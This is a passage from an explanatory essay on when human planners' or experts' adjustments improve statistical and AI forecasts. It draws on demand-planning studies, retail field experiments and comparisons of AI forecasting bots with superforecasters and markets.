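The size of an adjustment was a better guide to whether planners had the direction right. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners need good evidence before they risk a large change that senior managers might question, but make many small changes just to show that they are doing their job. Even so, cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments would mainly have saved time and wouldn't have made the forecasts more accurate overall.

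The planners' decisions also revealed which way the software was wrong. The table shows the median error before and after they changed a forecast.

| Forecasts | Software's median error | Planners' median error |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by manufacturers | 9.8% too low | 9.4% too high |
| Lowered by manufacturers | 14.0% too high | 2.2% too low |
| Raised by the retailer | 0.0% | 39.2% too high |
| Lowered by the retailer | 22.3% too high | 3.6% too low |

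Anyone who knew only that a manufacturer's planners had raised a forecast could have predicted that the software's figure was too low. The software was therefore not efficient relative to those planners, even though their upward adjustments increased the average error. The planners had noticed something real but overreacted to it, like the doctor who replaced a 30% risk with 95%.

The retailer's planners often weren't trying to predict the most likely sales when they made the upward adjustments that look useless. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out. That figure is a failed override if judged as a prediction, but it might be a sensible amount to stock. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the practice, because nobody at the company had worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, and other managers could easily mistake the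 higher figure for a forecast.

Sales records may also make downward adjustments look better than they are. If planners cut a forecast from 100 to 80 and the company makes only 80 units, it can't sell more than 80 even if customers want 100. Companies usually hold some spare stock, which should limit this problem.

### How much of each adjustment to keep

A company could ban upward adjustments, the kind of override that does harm. Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, and that such a ban would have increased the improvement to over 20 points. The second figure seems to be an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the improvement would be about 9 points, which is still much better than 3.6.

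But a ban would also discard whatever the planners knew when they raised a forecast. An alternative is to keep part of each adjustment, and a regression on past sales can estimate how much:

sales = c × (software's forecast) + k × (planner's adjustment) + error.

The adjustment is the planner's forecast minus the software's. If the planners' forecasts were the best possible, c and k would both be 1. If their adjustments contained no information, k would be 0. With c fixed at 1, k is the earlier formula's optimal weight on the planner's forecast.

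Suppose that the software forecasts sales of 100 for each of four products, and that the planner raises all four forecasts.

| Product | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Forecast keeping 40% of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 110 | 104 |
| B | 120 | 90 | 108 |
| C | 130 | 110 | 112 |
| D | 140 | 125 | 116 |

To find k, multiply each adjustment by the amount by which sales exceeded the software's forecast, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared adjustments:

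k = (10×10 − 20×10 + 30×10 + 40×25) / (10² + 20² + 30² + 40²) = 1,200 / 3,000 = 0.4.

The software's forecasts have a mean squared error of 231 and the planner's adjusted forecasts have one of 381, so the overrides failed. Keeping only 40% of each adjustment reduces the error to 111. A real company would need data on many more products and would have to test the 40% figure on later sales.

In general, making the adjustments in full changes the mean squared error by (1 − 2k) times the average squared adjustment. Overrides therefore increase the error whenever k is below one half, but they are uninformative only if k is zero.

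Fildes and colleagues estimated k separately for upward and downward adjustments. For the manufacturers, k was 0.45 for upward adjustments and 0.99 for downward ones. For the retailer, it was 0.27 and 0.62. The manufacturers' planners had therefore made their downward adjustments almost exactly the right size, but should have made their upward ones less than half as large.

The researchers then tested these corrections on later forecasts that they hadn't used to estimate them. The table gives median percentage errors.

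| Forecasts | Software | Planners | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by manufacturers | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| Lowered by manufacturers | 19.2% | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| Raised by the retailer | 26.1% | 41.8% | 21.1% |
| Lowered by the retailer | 28.0% | 19.4% | 11.8% |

For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the correction had a lower median error than the software alone but a slightly higher average error (32.9% versus 32.3%). The retailer's large improvements don't all reflect what its planners knew, because the correction also reduced the software's own forecasts by about a tenth, which the retailer could have done without consulting anyone.

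The software was also fairly crude. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales was more accurate than using the software's forecasts, so planners might have improved the forecasts just by looking at the latest figures. To test this, the researchers added the most recent sales and forecast error to the regression. The estimates of k fell to 0.42 for upward adjustments and 0.80 for downward ones at the manufacturers, and to 0.20 and 0.37 at the retailer. The planners' adjustments still helped to predict sales, but recent sales seem to explain much of the success of the retailer's downward adjustments.

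An automatic correction may stop working. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners might put in less effort if they know software will change their figures, or distort their forecasts to cancel out the correction. Planners' biases could also change, for instance after training. The company would need to re-estimate k regularly.

### Half model, half manager

A simpler rule is to average the two forecasts. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers with statistical models in five business forecasting situations. A combination of the two always did better than either alone. Its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better single forecast, which implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65.

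Blattberg and Hoch recommended a rule of thumb, "50% model + 50% manager". *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a literature review, notes that this rule suited their data because models and managers were about equally accurate. When two unbiased forecasts have errors of the same size, equal weights are the best possible, however strongly the errors are correlated.

The rule is less suitable for planners who have already seen the software's forecast. Averaging their final figure with the software's halves every adjustment, which is right only if k is about one half. In Fildes and colleagues' later data, halving the manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the average percentage error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but halving their downward adjustments, which had been about the right size, raised it from 29.8% to 49.3%. A company that applied the rule to every adjustment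 would therefore lose most of the benefit of its planners' best ones.

### Do planners know much that the software doesn't?

Later evidence is less favourable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales.

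This study seriously challenges the idea that planners usually know something valuable. It covers more companies than the original four-company study, and two of the same researchers carried it out. But planners who misuse useful information would produce the same weak evidence as planners who have none.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also found that correcting the planners' biases made their forecasts more accurate. That alone doesn't show that the planners knew anything. If their adjustments were pure noise, the right correction would remove them entirely, and the planners' forecasts would improve by reverting to the software's. The same caution applies to *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010), which found that much of the error in planners' final forecasts was predictable and that a simple correction based on the adjustment removed a good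 deal of it. The corrected forecasts show that planners have residual information only if they beat the software's forecasts after those, too, have been corrected for any bias.

Planners may have more to add when sales are hard to predict from history. The 2024 review describes a study by Sanders and Ritzman in which a statistical method did about as well as experienced warehouse planners on products with steady sales, but the planners did better on products with highly variable sales. In a series of studies at a British healthcare company, managers were good at choosing which statistical forecasts to revise, though their revisions were too optimistic. An average over all products could easily hide this kind of knowledge.

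Planners can use promotion plans and supplier emails, which a program that extrapolates past sales can't read. Language models can read them too, so some of the planners' advantage may not last. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that revise statistical forecasts in the planners' place, using a limited set of actions that they must support with evidence.

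### Two experiments on profit

A more accurate forecast isn't necessarily more profitable, so two field experiments in car parts retailing measured profit directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that letting merchants adjust forecasts raised profitability by 4.92%.

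In the first experiment, an algorithm flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. The retailer randomly assigned stores to follow either the buyers' decisions or the algorithm's for 12 months. For new parts with growing sales, the buyers' overrides raised profits by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But the great majority of the parts were mature or declining, so the overrides lost money overall.

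The researchers think that buyers did better on new parts because suppliers had told them about early demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who gets them from the manufacturer. Parts makers such as Bosch therefore see demand before a retailer has any sales history for its algorithm to use. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers often discussed this kind of information.

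In the second experiment, merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide what to stock. This lets a merchant's information affect the decision without overriding it. Suppose a part is worth stocking if the store expects to sell at least two a year. The algorithm predicts one sale, the merchant predicts three, and the best combination gives the merchant's forecast a weight of 40%. The combined forecast is 1.8, so the store should still drop the part, even though the merchant knew something useful. A merchant who can only accept or reject the algorithm's recommendation will keep the part.

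The first experiment also tested overrides in only one direction. The algorithm recommended removing parts, so a buyer who overruled it had to be more optimistic about the part. These overrides resemble the upward adjustments that did so badly in Fildes and colleagues' data. In the second experiment, merchants moved forecasts up and down, and their adjustments averaged close to zero.

Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix gives enough detail to estimate k for the second experiment. The adjustments had a variance of 2,361, and their covariance with the algorithm's shortfall (actual demand minus its forecast) was 2,065. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives k ≈ 0.87, well above the one half needed for adjustments to help when made in full. The merchants achieved about 98% of the largest reduction in error variance possible from rescaling their adjustments. Their average adjustment was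 only 0.32 units, so they weren't raising profits just by stocking more of everything.

These figures suggest that the algorithm wasn't efficient relative to the merchants, although some of their success may have come from correcting mistakes that a better algorithm would have avoided.

The choice of measure affects how good the second group of merchants looks. The researchers compared forecast errors for the more and less profitable halves of the products, after dividing each forecast by the number of stores under review. Merchants' adjustments reduced the mean squared error for the more profitable half from 2.55 to 1.81. The error for the other half rose from 2.18 to 2.69, though that could be due to chance. A simple average over products would therefore show little improvement. Measuring by profit gives more weight to the products that earn the most, and the top fifth accounted for about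 97% of the total gain. The merchants may have taken more care over those products because more money was at stake.

New products again benefited most. Adjustments reduced the mean squared error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35, but hardly changed it for established ones. But growing products made up only 3% of the total, so they can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Merchants in the second experiment also raised profits on established products with high margins.

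The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first experiment covered only parts that an algorithm had already marked as poor sellers. Neither experiment tested both kinds of intervention on the same products. A retailer could do that by randomly assigning stores to three groups: one where the algorithm decides alone, one where buyers can reject its decisions, and one where they can change only its forecasts. If buyers lowered profits in the second group and raised them in the third, the retailer would know that they had useful information and that letting them overrule the algorithm's decisions was the wrong way to use it.

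## People and language models forecasting the same events

The buyers in the car parts experiments had heard things from suppliers that weren't in the algorithm's data. People who forecast elections, wars or interest rates rarely have that kind of advantage over a language model that can search the news, because both work mostly from public information. Experts probably have less information that the model lacks in this kind of forecasting than in other areas.

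### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI bots and puts some of the same questions to ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then pools the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another, and compares the two teams' forecasts. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

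| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found a gap between people and bots so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters are still human, but their lead has shrunk. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

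ForecastBench is a benchmark that draws its questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing improving AI systems with forecasts people had made two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute had listed the same problem among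 its own caveats.

Markets seem harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI but weaker. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Traders who lose money tend not to publicise it, so the stories we hear are skewed towards successes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to people and bots. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written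 a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as skilled people, and may not yet be better than a busy market.

### Taking advice of unknown quality

Someone who consults a new model often has no record of its accuracy on their kind of question. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Yewon Byun and Bryan Wilder work out when such a person can still be sure of benefiting from consulting it. They assume the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how the AI's forecasts vary with theirs, which is easy to check. The person doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, only that the relationship is positive and has some minimum strength.

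The person might raise their forecast a little when the AI's forecast is above average and lower it a little when the AI's forecast is below average. The gain is guaranteed if this adjustment reduces the mean squared error under every possibility the person takes seriously.

If the two sets of errors are not positively correlated, the minimum strength is enough. A high forecast from the AI is then a sign that the outcome will be high, and it can't be a repetition of the person's mistake. When the AI's forecast is high, the person's forecast is too low on average, so raising it slightly helps.

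If the errors may be positively correlated, a small move towards the AI is guaranteed to help only if

γ < δ × Var(h | Y) / Var(h).

Here Y is the outcome, f is the AI's forecast, and h is the person's forecast, rescaled to fit outcomes as well as possible. The quantity δ is the smallest covariance between f and Y that the person considers possible. The quantity γ is the largest possible covariance between h and f among cases with the same outcome, and it measures the error the two forecasts share. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise, which equals the share of the variation in outcomes that those forecasts fail to explain. The more error the two share, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person, before the advice is safe to use.

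The condition has a simpler form. Since the person already knows how h and f vary together, it reduces to

δ > Cov(h, f).

Following the AI is sure to make a person more accurate only if the AI's forecasts are certain to covary more with the truth than with the person's own forecasts. Suppose that outcomes have a variance of 1, that the person's forecasts explain half of it, and that the covariance between the person's forecasts and the AI's is 0.45. If the AI's covariance with the truth might be as low as 0.4, following it even slightly could make the person less accurate. If that covariance is at least 0.5, following the AI slightly is safe. But if the AI's forecasts also have a variance of 1, the guaranteed reduction in the person's mean squared error is only 0.0025, from a starting value of 0.5.

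The condition is so strict because of uncertainty about how the forecasts relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder also prove that someone who knows this relationship fully can gain whenever the AI's forecast has a linear relationship with the truth beyond what the person's own forecast captures.

These results concern improvements on the human's forecasts, whereas efficiency depends on whether anyone can improve on the AI's. The same algebra works with the roles reversed. Suppose a company has a long record of its AI's forecasts but none for a newly hired analyst. It can safely adjust the AI's forecasts towards the analyst's only if the analyst's are certain to vary more with the truth than with the AI's. For the same amount of shared error, this gets harder as the AI improves, because a better AI leaves less of the outcome unexplained. Reversing the roles doesn't change the correlation between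 the errors, but the gains that the two researchers measured don't apply to the reversed case. Adding an AI's forecasts to a person's may help a lot when adding the person's to the AI's helps very little, or the reverse.

### How far people's errors match GPT-5's

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 on ForecastBench. They also compared human forecasts with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of each effect. They tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's. In the contrarian prompt, they told the model to give an unreasonable prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

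| | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, ordinary prompt | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Error correlation, contrarian prompt | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Mean squared error, people alone after rescaling | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| People with AI, ordinary prompt | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| People with AI, contrarian prompt | 0.153 | 0.00490 |

In the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt made the AI less accurate but more useful. Its mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it reduced people's error by about 6%, compared with about 3% with the ordinary prompt. That combination was the only one of 12 pairings of prompt and dataset that made the correlation negative, so a developer can't count on prompts like these to produce complementary forecasts.

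The ForecastBench figures are odd. Before rescaling, the people's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had an error of 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In another analysis, superforecasters scored about 0.11 on the benchmark's questions. GPT-5's error also fell by more than half, to 0.216, when the prompt asked for an unreasonable answer. An unusual set of outcomes or a mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes might explain these figures. Either way, there is little reason to trust the exact correlation of 0.96.

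The relationship between human and AI errors also varied by topic. The researchers fitted a formula for combining human and AI forecasts using all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. For survey experiments about immigration attitudes, this formula had a mean squared error of 0.0029, compared with 0.0005 for a formula fitted to that topic. For studies of framing, the choice of topics used to fit the formula made little difference. Weights learned from one kind of question may therefore be badly wrong for another.

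### Correlation that comes from luck

Even an accurate figure of 0.96 wouldn't show that people and GPT-5 knew the same things. On yes-or-no questions, chance in the outcome makes any two forecasters' errors correlate. If an event with a 60% chance doesn't happen, every sensible forecaster's probability turns out to have been too high, whatever they knew.

Suppose the chance of an event starts at 50%, and two unrelated facts each raise or lower it by 20 percentage points. The AI knows only the first fact, and the human knows only the second.

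| AI's forecast | Human's forecast | Events | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 100 | 90 |
| 70% | 30% | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 70% | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 30% | 100 | 10 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, and their forecasts are uncorrelated. But their errors have a correlation of 0.81, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Each forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.21, and someone with both forecasters' information could reduce it to 0.17, so the human's information is valuable despite the high correlation.

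If each fact moved the chance by only 10 points, the correlation would be 0.96, the same as in the ForecastBench data. The two forecasters would still have nothing in common except the events they were forecasting.

The theory avoids this problem because it defines shared error among cases with the same outcome. Among the events in the table that happened, the two forecasts have a correlation of −0.19, so the theory would guarantee a gain. But the correlations Byun and Wilder report seem to come from subtracting outcomes from forecasts, so they still include luck. Luck probably matters less in the survey experiments, where each outcome is an average over many participants. This may partly explain why the correlation there was so much lower.

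### Putting both forecasts in one regression

A better way to find out whether the human adds anything is to fit

outcome = c + α × (AI's forecast) + β × (human's forecast) + error.

If β is zero, economists say the AI's forecast "encompasses" the human's. In the example, α and β are both 1 and c is −0.5, so two forecasts of 70% combine to give 90%. The luck that inflated the correlation ends up in the error term. The constant and α also absorb any bias in the AI's forecasts. As with the matched-pairs test of the emergency physicians, a β of zero doesn't prove efficiency.

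The investment firm Bridgewater ran a version of this regression in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. The researchers combined the system's forecasts with prediction market prices, using weights constrained to be non-negative and add up to one.

| | 322 busy markets | 76 ForecastBench market questions |
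|---|---|---|
| AI's mean squared error | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market's mean squared error | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Best weight on the AI | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Best weight on the market | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Mean squared error of the combination | 0.106 | 0.079 |

In the busy markets, the AI was less accurate than the price but still improved on it.

On the ForecastBench questions, the AI forecast better than the market, and adding the market price to its forecasts seemed to make them slightly worse. But 76 questions are too few to settle whether the AI was efficient relative to the traders, since the 95% interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 0.58. The AI had also apparently been given the price already. In a separate comparison on the same questions, its mean squared error was 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. So the traders did know something useful, and adding the price again didn't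 help because the AI had already used it.

An AI doesn't always make good use of a human forecast in its prompt. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that showing models the human crowd's current forecast did not measurably improve their predictions of how new evidence would shift forecasts.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They added forecasts from four fairly weak language models that couldn't search the web. The best of the four had a mean squared error 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Yet a formula that combined the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, had an error 3.35% lower than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On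 1,173 later questions the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their total weight was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large market, the improvement was close to zero. A busy market's forecast probably already reflects most of what a weak model can work out, though participation is only a rough guide to accuracy. The models could add only about half as much to the existing forecast if they saw it before answering, which is another reason to collect both parties' judgments before either sees the other's.

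ForecastBench reverses the roles in the failed overrides by doctors and judges, with models overriding a good forecast and making it worse. Its organisers run their own models with and without the market price in the prompt. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, according to Dominus. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that models like these may still contain information that would improve the price, if someone else combined the two.

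### Can people still improve the best AI forecasts?

Human forecasts could clearly improve those of weaker models. The best pool of Tiwari and colleagues' four models had a mean squared error of 0.087. Adding existing forecasts, mostly from markets and crowds, reduced it to 0.073. In social science, a group led by Luke Hewitt, which collected the survey-experiment forecasts that Byun and Wilder used, found that people's forecasts and the AI's each contained independent information about the true effects.

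Current models leave less error for people to correct. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 effects from 21 recent papers, and its median error was only 0.053 standard deviations. Testing whether economists could still improve on its forecasts would require a regression that includes both the model's forecasts and theirs.

Published accuracy scores can provide a rough test of efficiency where nobody has run the regression. If an AI's forecasts are efficient, any forecasts that differ from them will have a higher mean squared error, by the average squared difference. So if people's forecasts differ from the AI's but are equally accurate, the AI is not efficient.

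On 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median forecast. If those figures are exactly right, the AI was efficient relative to the superforecasters only if their median forecast typically differed from the AI's forecast by about 6 percentage points. The general public's median forecast had an error of 0.1451, which would be consistent with efficiency if it typically differed from the AI's forecast by 19 points.

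*AIA Forecaster* doesn't report these disagreements, but its weights for the busy markets imply that the AI and the market price were typically about 21 points apart. If the superforecasters differed from the AI by even 10 points, the best weight on them would be about one third, and using that weight would reduce mean squared error by only about 1%.

The two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so the true difference in accuracy might be larger than the measured one. The test was also retrospective, so the AI's searches may occasionally have revealed what happened. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results did so, and that this hardly affected the scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, adds that the only live test covered 64 markets and included no superforecasters.

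The Metaculus tournaments are better suited to the question because the bots never saw the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus scores the two teams by 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. If the bots were efficient and typically gave 60% when the Pros gave 50%, they would win by about 2 points per question on average. Efficient bots that typically gave 70% in those cases would win by about 8.

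The bots lost to the Pros by 1.25 points in the spring, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. In the summer they lost by 0.26, and the reported p-value implies an interval of roughly 6 points either way. Both results count against efficiency if the teams often disagreed by 20 points. If they usually disagreed by 10 or less, the results can't rule out efficiency, but the Pros' forecasts wouldn't change the bots' much in that case.

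The teams seem to have seen questions differently. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. Pooling the forecasts might have avoided some of the worst misses on each side. Metaculus' spring analysis doesn't include a pooled forecast, although the platform has the data to calculate one. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the future belongs to "Superforecasters plus AI". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that claim, and a pooled forecast would be the obvious way to test it.

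One season's data would probably not be enough to detect the weight on people's forecasts. Suppose that the AI has a mean squared error of 0.1 and that people typically differ from it by 10 percentage points. With 99 questions, as in the spring tournament, the estimated weight on the people would have a standard error of about 0.3. Metaculus would need nearly 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true weight of 0.3. It could get closer by combining seasons, but the bots change so quickly that it could learn little about the bots of late 2026 from weights estimated on 2025 data.

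Pooling should also account for skill. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots. A strong AI averaged with a large crowd of amateurs might do similarly badly.

Some of the accuracy of AI forecasters may come from people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that an AI can find market prices or crowd forecasts in its training data or search results and copy them. An AI that does this well may be efficient relative to the crowd because it already has the crowd's forecast, but its efficiency then depends on the crowd. If traders gave up because they could no longer beat the AI, the AI would lose an input that reduced the AIA Forecaster's error by about 12%.
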